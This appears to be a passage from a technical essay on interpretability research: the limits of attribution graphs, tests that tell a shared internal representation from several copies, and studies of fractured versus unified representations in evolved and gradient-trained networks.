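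Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention is frozen, inhibiting a feature almost automatically weakens the features it connects to directly, because the intervention uses the same weights as the graph. The informative effects are therefore those further along and on the model's answer. The change to "Sacramento" is an effect on the answer, so it establishes that at least one computation reads the state and uses it to choose a capital.

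### Why one graph can't measure fan-out

The "Texas" features have edges to several other nodes in this graph, but counting them may miss other readers, because the graph includes only contributions to one output on one prompt. Computations that use "Texas" to name the governor or the largest city add nothing to "Austin", so they would be missing even if they existed and were active. The graph also leaves out inactive features, including any that "Texas" has switched off, which count as readers too. Ameisen and colleagues found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people suppress others that would lead the model to say it can't answer.

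Pruning then removes active readers that matter little to the chosen output. For one acronym prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes, while a looser one left 236. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them to keep graphs readable, so the number of surviving edges isn't a natural measure of anything.

Freezing attention patterns hides other readers too. An attention head can use a feature in its query or key, where the feature affects which position the head copies from. But the graph holds the attention pattern fixed, so it shows only what the head copied. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question without showing how the model had picked out 1945. They found by hand three features that activate on correct answers and strongly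 affect the result, probably because these features direct attention. Their interventions normally keep attention patterns fixed as well, and so miss the same readers.

Transcoders can also give a misleading count of representations. They sometimes split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Cross-layer transcoders can also merge features from different layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it is a serious drawback when testing whether computations share a representation, because a single feature in the graph may stand for several representations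 in different layers, each with its own readers.

### Combining prompts and using fixed weights

Finding the fan-out of "Texas" would require graphs for many questions about the state. A researcher could list the features that receive strong input from "Texas" in each graph, merge the lists, and test every candidate with an intervention. The result would still be only a minimum. Lindsey and colleagues note that their search for mechanisms that recur across prompts gives only a lower bound on how general those mechanisms are, because two different features may be fragments of one mechanism.

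*Circuit-Diff* (2026) offers a way to pool graphs over several phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores over all token positions, since these shift with the wording, and scales the total by the prompt's median. It then averages across m phrasings:

pooled score = ((score₁^ρ + … + scoreₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = ½, the average favors breadth. A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings gets 1, while a feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the average favors peaks, and the same two features get 1 and 2. A high breadth score shows that a feature recurs across different phrasings of a fact. Measuring fan-out would also require varying the question and scoring the connections that leave the feature.

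Tracing backward from a representation identifies the features that write it, not those that read it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that lead to a probe for a concept such as toxicity instead of to an output word. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, although the rest of each graph varied a good deal. This is evidence that a common core of features writes the concept.

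Researchers can also leave individual prompts aside and look at weights that never change. The *virtual weight* from feature s to feature t is the dot product of everything s writes in the layers before t with the direction that t reads. It could in principle reveal every feature that takes input from "Texas" through the residual stream. The difficulty is interference between overlapping features. In the 18-layer model, many of the very largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

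V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it ignores connections through attention. It also handles suppression badly, because a feature that always switches another off is never active alongside it. Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to interpret, with two-digit addition as the main exception. A later section covers measures of how broadly a model's own weights read a direction.

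Grouping and labelling features by hand also limits how many graphs researchers can compare. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of this work, and *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups features into supernodes and describes them. *ADAG* uses the model's own MLP neurons in its experiments, which avoids the errors of a replacement model, but these neurons are harder to interpret than a replacement model's features.

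### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Sometimes a graph contains too many error nodes to trace. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal.

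A more basic worry is that the replacement model may contain mechanisms that the real model lacks. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disabling every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the real model. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same changes in both models, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers, so a single edge is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

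Several groups have reimplemented the method. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode and Google DeepMind describes the results. On a version of the Dallas prompt, Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B also activates "Texas" features and has shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the same kind of graph to multilingual models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a model that processes images. These studies show that the method works outside Anthropic, but they have the same limitations.

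Comparing a graph with a mechanism already found by other means is more revealing. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that suppress earlier years and promote later ones across a wide range of starting years. Goodfire's graph also contained features that promote later years, but in tests on about 100 starting years, some were very narrow. One contributed only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. The joint review attributes this narrowness to training that rewards sparse features, and warns that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate lookup rules. A graph that looks like a bag of heuristics is therefore weak evidence that the model itself works that way.

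The most useful improvements for counting readers concern attention. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, notes that the original graphs also add up contributions from different heads, so one edge can combine several heads that each read the same feature. Researchers can recover part of what is missing by breaking down the score that determines where a head attends. If the vectors at two positions are sums of features dᵢ and eⱼ with activations aᵢ and bⱼ, the score is approximately

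Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ M eⱼ)

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one pair of features attracts the head's attention or repels it. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses this to explain a head that attends from "gleam" to the end of an earlier line that finished with "dream", and finds features for the "ea" sound at the end of a line.

With 235 active features at each position, there are more than 55,000 feature pairs for one attention head and two positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by finding a few small subspaces in which queries and keys match, each with an interpretable meaning. The research group OpenMOSS replaced attention itself with interpretable units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now produces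 graphs with these units for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that led each unit to attend where it did. A feature that appears in those pairs has a reader that the original graphs would not have shown.

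## How to tell one shared representation from several copies

Suppose path patching showed that the taxi network's scores for legal moves and its signal for direction both depend on the taxi's location. They could still get the location in any of three ways:

- The network works out the location once and stores it in one representation, which both computations read.
- The network works out the location once but writes it in two places, and each computation reads one of the copies.
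- Two parts of the network each work out the location from the turns, and each computation reads one of the results. The two usually agree because they start from the same turns.

A probe can't tell these arrangements apart, because the activations contain the location in all of them. Edits and mistakes can:

| Arrangement | An edit to one representation changes | If the network gets the location wrong |
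|---|---|---|
| One shared representation | both answers | both answers go wrong |
| Copies from a common source | one answer | both go wrong if the source was wrong |
| Separate estimates | one answer | usually only one goes wrong |

A researcher needs both tests because edits don't distinguish between copies with a common source and separate estimates, and mistakes don't distinguish between those copies and a shared representation.

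### A toy model of two copies

Suppose a network only has to record whether the taxi is on the east side of town (x = 1) or the west side (x = −1). Its activation is

h = x(u_a + u_b)

where u_a and u_b are unit vectors at right angles. Question 1 reads h · u_a and question 2 reads h · u_b. With u_a = (1, 0) and u_b = (0, 1), the activation is (1, 1) in the east and (−1, −1) in the west.

Probes along u_a and u_b each recover x perfectly. Researchers often choose an edit by subtracting the average activation for one value of the variable from the average for another. Here the difference of means is (2, 2), which points midway between u_a and u_b. The table shows what happens when a researcher edits a ride in the west with values from a ride in the east.

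| Edit | Activation | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Along the difference of means | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Along u_a | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Along u_b | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The difference-of-means edit changes both answers correctly, so it looks like evidence for a shared representation even though each question reads its own copy.

A second network could have exactly the same activations, but with both questions reading the average of the two coordinates. An edit along u_a gives (1, −1), whose average is zero, so both answers move halfway. No edit can move one answer without the other. The two networks can't be told apart by their activations on ordinary rides, because they differ only in how the questions read those activations.

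Researchers should therefore learn the edit direction from one question and test it on the others. How they learn it matters too. In the two-copy network, an exchange along a direction at angle θ from u_a, turned towards u_b, changes the answers by

question 1: 1 + cos 2θ + sin 2θ

question 2: 1 − cos 2θ + sin 2θ

Searching for the largest effect on question 1 gives θ = 22.5°. This edit changes the answer to question 1 by 2.41, more than the required 2, and the answer to question 2 by 1. The researcher would see the edit transfer halfway, even though the two copies are completely separate. Searching for a change of exactly 2 gives two solutions, u_a and the difference of means, and the second changes both answers.

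So even full transfer isn't conclusive. As a safeguard, the researcher can prefer the smallest edit that works, which here is u_a (a change of length 2, against 2.83 for the difference of means). The researcher can also search for an edit that changes the answer to question 1 but not the answer to question 2. These edits should be made at tokens that come before the question. A transformer's activations there can't depend on which question follows, so the edit can't just alter processing specific to question 1.

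### Directions that always occur together

If every input sets u_a and u_b to the same value, it is unclear whether they should count as two representations. We can describe the same network using an axis m, midway between u_a and u_b, and an axis n, at right angles to m. The activation then lies entirely along m, which both questions read. A change along n would affect the answers to the two questions in opposite ways, but no input activates n. This description, with one representation and two readers, is as exact as the description with two copies.

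The most useful way to decide is to check which neurons write the two directions, u_a and u_b. If one neuron writes u_a + u_b as a single output vector, no input can make the two directions disagree, so it makes sense to count one representation. If separate neurons write u_a and u_b, an unusual ride could activate one neuron without the other, so the directions are copies even if they always agree in the training data.

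In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In one model, the token for an opening bracket writes to three separate channels of the residual stream, and an attention head adds the three to compute how deeply a list is nested. The three channels are one representation for this head, because the same token writes to all of them and the head uses only their sum. But another computation could read one channel alone. Gao and colleagues merged redundant parts like these to simplify their circuits. They warned that merging can hide superposition, though they thought the redundancy here was probably harmless.

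### Transfer in language models

Experiments on language models often find partial transfer. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) learned subspaces that carry the result of an arithmetic problem, then used them to edit problems with a different operation or in a different modality, which worked to some extent. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tested directions that influence whether a model relies on context or memory. Directions learned on another task had some effect, but much less than directions learned on the task itself.

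Both studies included useful controls. *Beyond the Readout* adjusted for how well edits could work in each condition, because a weak result could otherwise mean only that the new task is hard to edit. It also compared the learned subspaces with random ones of the same size, drawn from directions that the activations occupy, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size has an effect. Even with good controls, partial transfer is compatible with two separate copies, as the toy model shows.

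Transfer can also come from processing that the two questions share after the model has used the variable. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some of the same attention heads mattered in two tasks, but both tasks had "yes" or "no" answers. The heads might handle evidence in both tasks or just yes-or-no answers. It's better to choose questions with different kinds of answers, such as a city and a year.

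If an edit has no effect, copies may be the reason. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a model had to infer a task from worked examples in its prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at any single position, in any of the model's 28 layers, never switched it to another task. Replacing the activations at all the example outputs together switched the task up to 96% of the time at layer 8. Probably each example's output carries its own copy, and the unedited copies outweigh the edited one. However, only 7 of 56 task pairs reached a 50% success rate, and the successful pairs had similar output formats, so the copies may record the format more than the task.

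### Shared mistakes

Suppose the network gets the taxi's location wrong on 10% of rides, and the readers add no errors of their own. If legality and direction share one representation, both go wrong on the same 10% of rides. If each has its own independent estimate that is wrong 10% of the time, both go wrong on the same ride only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Sober made the same comparison for two responses of a chimpanzee.

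The test still works when the readers are imperfect. If each reader also fails on 5% of the rides where the location is right, each answer is wrong on 14.5% of rides. With a shared representation, both answers are wrong on about 10.2% of rides, while independent answers with the same error rates would both be wrong on 2.1%.

The main weakness is that some inputs are hard for every computation. Suppose 20% of rides are hard, and two separate estimates each fail on half of the hard rides and on none of the easy ones. Each is wrong on 10% of all rides, but both are wrong on 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. If instead both estimates fail on the same 10% of rides because those rides are so hard, and on no others, their errors coincide exactly as they would with a shared representation.

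This confound is realistic. Gao and colleagues found that their weight-sparse models struggled to predict largely the same tokens as ordinary models. These are different networks, so no shared representation can explain the overlap.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing rides of similar difficulty. Among the hard rides in the 20% example, two separate estimates would both be wrong on 25%, while a shared representation with the same error rate would make both answers wrong on 50%. Researchers can also check whether both answers fit the same wrong location. If the taxi is at 72nd Street, two separate estimates are unlikely to both put it at 79th unless something in the input points there.

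Another option is to run one ride many times with random noise added to the activation, which keeps the difficulty of the ride constant. Independent noise along u_a and u_b changes the two answers independently in the two-copy toy model, but always moves them together in the network where both answers are read from the average.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a representation to see what breaks can suggest copies where the network normally uses only one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this problem after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They illustrate it with a signal x that carries a value u, and a later component f that adds to the result:

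y = x + f(x, u)

Normally x = u and f contributes nothing, so y = u. If a researcher sets x to zero, f supplies u instead, so y doesn't change and appears never to have depended on x. The network does have a second route for u, through f, but uses it only when the main one fails.

The same null result occurs if f = −x. Here f always cancels x, so y is zero with or without x, and x really has no net effect. Path patching holds f at its normal value while x changes. In both cases y then falls by u, which shows that y depends directly on x. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking f on the normal run, where it is zero for self-repair and −u for cancellation.

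### The dispute over subspace edits

Edits can also succeed by opening a path that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden values:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we edit a run with x = 1 by replacing its component along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ with the component from a run with x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, which is the right answer for x = 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed.

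Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP that was meant to carry the order of the two names. Exchanging values along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but exchanging the MLP's entire activation strengthened that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

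In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such cases illusions. They applied the same test to h₃, which everyone agrees is a good direction. After they removed the part that doesn't affect the output, the edit gave 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test too.

That result depends on a choice of scale. The remaining part has a length of about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1 before making the edit. If we do, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. The network has just one output, and therefore only one direction that affects it.

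The other objections in the reply are stronger. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half still matters, since several components often contribute to one signal. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other fact's answer, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

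Testing on new questions is a stricter version of that advice, but it doesn't rule out dormant paths. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, where later attention heads read the order of the names. If several questions depended on that order, an edit in the MLP could change the answers to all of them. The questions would share a representation, but the researcher would be wrong about where it is.

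Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest checking every learned edit against an exchange of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of exchanging each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of exchanging the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In the two-copy toy model, the direction at 22.5° moves the answer to question 1 by 2.41 and the remainder moves it by −0.41, for a total of 2.

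The excesses were much larger in real models. In a small Qwen model, a direction trained to change the verdict on a film review as much as possible moved the answer three times as far as exchanging the whole final activation did. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the input removed most of the excess. Tests for sharing should use a target like this, because an edit that overshoots on one question can also affect the answer to another.

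### Split features and rewritten states

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can miscount representations even when the edits work. One cause is *feature splitting*, in which one concept splits into several narrow features, as with "during" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each narrow feature has edges to later features only on the prompts that activate it, so one shared representation could look like several.

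In *feature absorption*, a specific dictionary feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the network represents Broadway as g + p, where g means "in Manhattan" and p means "Broadway". If training penalizes each active feature, the dictionary can reduce the penalty by learning a "Broadway" feature that writes g + p and leaving its "Manhattan" feature off. Editing the "Manhattan" feature then has no effect for Broadway, although the network still uses g there. Researchers can avoid both problems by learning the direction from the network's own activations and using dictionary features only to suggest where to look.

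Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how well dictionaries recover units that are already known. They trained a language model on children's stories in which only 8 of each layer's 8,192 MLP neurons can be active at once, so the vectors that the neurons write are a known reference. They gave the dictionaries the correct size and number of active features, which researchers don't know for ordinary models. The closest feature's cosine similarity to the true vector averaged 0.709 for a transcoder, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder.

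Depth causes a different problem. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that when a network updates a state step by step, each new version has to sit in a deeper layer than the last, where shallow layers at later positions can't read it. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that Fred took his fishing pole and drove to "the bank". The model discussed footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find an ATM there.

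Work on another model, Gemma2-9B, suggests why Gemini's two answers conflicted. Gemma2-9B settled on the river meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, too late for the shallow layers to use it when processing the following words. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models are much less prone to this mistake. Gemini's answers are evidence against a single representation used for both questions, though the question about an ATM may itself have led Gemini to revise its interpretation.

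For the same reason, an edit at one layer can miss readers that use an earlier or later version of the state. After editing layer 10, a researcher can probe layer 20. If the new value appears there, the later version came from the edited one. If layer 20 still has the old value, the network computed it from something other than the edited version.

### Networks with a known structure

The most direct way to calibrate these tests is to run them on networks whose structure is known. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains, a compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, but those weights look unlike the ones training produces. A collection called InterpBench therefore contains compiled networks that have been retrained so that their components keep the same roles but their weights look more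 like those of ordinary trained networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar training to build networks that do the same task by different mechanisms. A researcher could use this approach to build one network that stores a variable once and another that stores it twice, then check whether a test tells them apart.

Readers are much easier to list in weight-sparse transformers, because each neuron has so few connections, although the structure of these models isn't chosen in advance. In one of the models from Gao and colleagues, the four components that determine whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. A researcher could examine the other 32 one by one. The drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation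 as ordinary models of similar ability. Even here, shared parts don't imply a shared variable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a method for detecting whether several operations share one representation. They built small transformers in which the operations use one common store, separate stores, a mixture of the two, or a variable spread over many components. Their method records the network's state before choosing the operation, then fits a model of each arrangement to the responses. It picks the arrangement with the shortest total description, counting both the size of the fitted model and its errors.

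The method identified 14 of 16 networks correctly. Both mistakes were among the four networks with separate stores, one of which it classified as shared and another as a mixture. Telling separate stores from a shared one matters most here, and four networks are too few to estimate how often the method gets this wrong.

On two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, the shared arrangement gave the shortest description. But it predicted the responses only slightly better than separate stores did, so most of its advantage came from its simplicity. It would also give the shortest description of a network that holds two copies that always agree, because one code describes both. Ma and colleagues therefore intervened on the models as well. Blocking the paths they had identified removed about 75% of the effect on the answers, compared with 15% for similar control paths. This is good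 evidence that the models use those paths. To rule out copies, a researcher would still have to look for an edit that changes one operation's answer without changing the others.

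## Networks that draw a single picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's position (its coordinates x and y, and its distance from the centre) and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. These positions are the network's only inputs, so the finished picture shows its output in every case. We can also make a picture for each neuron by colouring every pixel according to how active the neuron is there, which shows the neuron's activity for every possible input. Nobody can do this for a language model, because nobody can list every input it might receive.

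The main example is a nearly symmetrical skull. A network could compute each pixel's distance from the vertical midline and use that value to draw both halves, or it could learn each half separately. Both methods would produce the same image, but the neurons' pictures would differ between them.

### Two ways to make the same skull

The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, each drawn by its own small network, and chose the ones they liked. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by randomly changing the chosen networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users could publish an image for others to continue from, and often had no target in mind. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face.

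A single neuron can make a picture symmetrical. NEAT can give a neuron the function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value at x and −x. Anything in the picture that depends on x only through this neuron will be the same on both sides.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to compare this network with one that learned the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Gradient descent got stuck all three times they tried it on the evolved network's irregular wiring, so they rewrote that network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, adding neurons that pass a value along unchanged wherever a connection had skipped layers. They then gave this layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to minimise the squared error over all 65,536 pixels of the image. The skull it learned to draw looks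 identical to the evolved network's.

This is a good way to match the networks, because the trained network could have learned the evolved solution. But the layered version has many possible connections that evolution never used, so gradient descent had more ways to reach a messier solution.

### What the neurons show

In the evolved skull network, the neurons' pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way. The network contains only 24 distinct pictures, and some correspond to recognisable parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks and become symmetrical only at the output.

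The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image:

| Image | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens the mouth, another makes an eye wink | Changes distort the skull and nearly always break its symmetry |
| Butterfly | Changes are recognisable and keep the wings matched | Changes often break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around without changing the rest | A change in the apple's size also changes the stem |

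They chose examples that showed each network at its best while still being typical, and published the full set.

The network computes every pixel with the same weights, so changing one weight works like a common edit, and each pixel serves as a question. When changing a weight opens the mouth evenly on both sides, the computations for the two sides must share something that the weight affects.

Kumar and colleagues use four terms for these differences. A representation is *fractured* if the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is *entangled* if things that should be independent, like the apple's size and its stem, affect one another. A *unified* representation has a single mechanism for each concept, and a *factored* one keeps independent concepts apart. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training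 towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled.

For the skull, the network could share one variable, the distance from the midline, |x|. In a unified network, the computations for the eyes and the mouth all read it. A fractured network handles the two sides separately, much as the taxi network could hold separate estimates of the taxi's location. Those estimates could disagree during a single ride, but a pixel is only ever on one side, so the mechanisms for left and right never have to give an answer for the same input. This kind of fracture is therefore closer to a bag of heuristics than to two copies of a record. The distance from the midline is also so easy to compute from the input that it wouldn't count as a learned world model under Li and colleagues' definition.

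The neurons' pictures can mislead as well. Consider

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A separate neuron could compute each term. The first neuron's picture is blank on the left and the second's is blank on the right, so the network looks fractured. But if every later neuron uses only their sum, the two sides share all later computation. A network's shared variable may therefore be a combination of neurons that look irregular individually.

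Kumar and colleagues checked for a hidden shared variable in two ways. They redrew the trained skull network's activity along its principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most, and found it slightly more orderly but still far from the evolved network's. They also changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, and the contrast between the two networks remained. Networks with only the standard ReLU function, max(0, x), looked fractured too. These results make a hidden shared variable less likely, although the researchers judged them by eye.

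### A test based on forgetting

Lehman and Stanley (2026) quantified the difference in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained each network on only part of its picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original. After each of 30 cycles, they measured the error in the rest of the picture. The evolved networks kept the rest largely intact, while the networks trained by gradient descent gradually corrupted it, even with the best settings from a search over sizes and training methods.

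The variations came from changing weights in the evolved networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used an image-editing model to make new targets for the skull. The evolved network still forgot less, though results varied by target. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks also made them forget more.

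They ran a simpler version with the function y = |x|, retraining networks only on positive x to change the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. A network hand-built to share the symmetry forgot less than trained networks, as long as the slope changed in small steps.

These results are better evidence about entanglement than about fracture. Take a completely fractured network with a separate weight for each side:

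y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a = b = 1

Retraining on positive x changes only a, because the second term is zero there. The left side keeps its slope of 1 throughout, so this network shows no forgetting. To detect sharing, a researcher should instead measure the left side's slope while the right side has its new slope. If the network shares the symmetry, the left slope should have changed too.

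### From one skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same internal disorder. When they asked GPT-3 for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten all three times. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same with an ape's hand. They take these failures as evidence that the models use separate mechanisms for tasks that a single mechanism could handle.

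That conclusion doesn't follow from the answers alone. GPT-3 might have one mechanism for addition that received a wrong number from the sentence about birds. These are also old models, and Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 got every version of the counting question right. They reply that better answers might hide the same fracture, as the trained network's skull does. This is true, but it means that only tests inside the models, not their answers, can establish or refute the hypothesis.

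The skull networks are a weak guide to what such tests would find. They were trained on every input they would ever receive, so a rule that also works on new inputs would not have improved their performance. A language model regularly processes new text, where a shared mechanism could help. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to share the symmetry. The skull networks also lack a residual stream, so each layer has to pass on anything that later layers need.

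The evidence comes from only three of the thousands of images on Picbreeder, and people steered the evolution of all three. Users tend to like symmetry. They also chose among the mutated offspring of earlier choices, so a network whose picture was ruined by small changes was less likely to have descendants. Human selection may have directly rewarded the property measured by changing the weights, while gradient descent had only a target image to match. The evolved networks prove that well-organised solutions exist, but not that evolution is a better method in general, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it is.

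In a 2011 experiment cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images without human choices. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the human users with vision-language models, but its goal is to recreate Picbreeder's conditions, not necessarily the quality of its representations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions on Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. If so, the trained skull doesn't reflect a general limit of gradient descent.

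### When training favours one variable over several

The philosopher David Freeborn, whose hypothesis of fractured understanding came up earlier, argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) that by default, networks learn a patchwork rather than a unified representation. He gives three reasons. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, including piece by piece. Gradient descent makes small local improvements, so it tends to find the pieces before any rule that connects them. Once the pieces give the right answers, the error is zero and nothing pushes the network to reorganise.

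He identifies two conditions that can overcome this: sustained pressure towards simpler solutions, and a simple regularity in the domain that the network can represent. He adds, more tentatively, that the input format may need to preserve the regularity. The skull met the second condition, since the architecture could represent the evolved solution, but the training that Kumar and colleagues describe minimised only squared error.

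The two-copy network from the previous section shows how such pressure can work. The two numbers in its activation are always equal. Question 1 reads the first, with weights (1, 0), and question 2 the second, with weights (0, 1). We can split the weights for question 1 into two parts:

(1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)

The second part contributes nothing, because ½ − ½ = 0. Training on squared error alone leaves the weights unchanged, since both answers are already right. If we add *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks every weight, the squared error keeps the first part from shrinking too far but doesn't stop the second from shrinking toward zero. The weights for both questions therefore approach (½, ½), and the sum of their squares falls from 2 to about 1. Weight decay has turned the two copies into one shared representation, because both answers now depend on the average of the two numbers,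 and editing either number changes both answers.

This works only because the copies always agree and both are available for answering either question. Weight decay can't merge copies this way if a transformer writes one of them too late for an early reader to use.

Freeborn's example is grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, in a small transformer that learns *modular addition*, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 5 = 3. After the jump, a single algorithm based on rotations handles every pair of numbers. Freeborn contrasts this with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in language models, which he sees as under no pressure to compress arithmetic in particular. The contrast fits his account but doesn't test it, because the two cases also differ in their training data and in how they represent numbers.

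He also overstates the role of weight decay when he claims that the small transformer would never move beyond memorising without it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite several studies in which the change occurred without weight decay. Their experiments support the broader idea that pressure towards simplicity helps. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. On division modulo 97, a transformer with this reward and weight decay typically needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise as one with weight decay alone. The same reward made the neurons' pictures more regular in a network that draws the butterfly.

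Whether a network keeps different variables apart is a separate matter. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived exact conditions for this in a simple linear network. Its neurons can't have negative activity, it must reproduce its inputs perfectly, and it minimises the squares of its activities and weights. Suppose two uncorrelated variables s₁ and s₂ each average zero and range from −1 to 1. The network could have a mixed neuron with activity s₁ + s₂ + b, or replace it with two neurons, s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂. Each constant must be just large enough to prevent negative activity, so b₁ = b₂ = 1. The mixed neuron costs less if

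b² < b₁² + b₂² = 2

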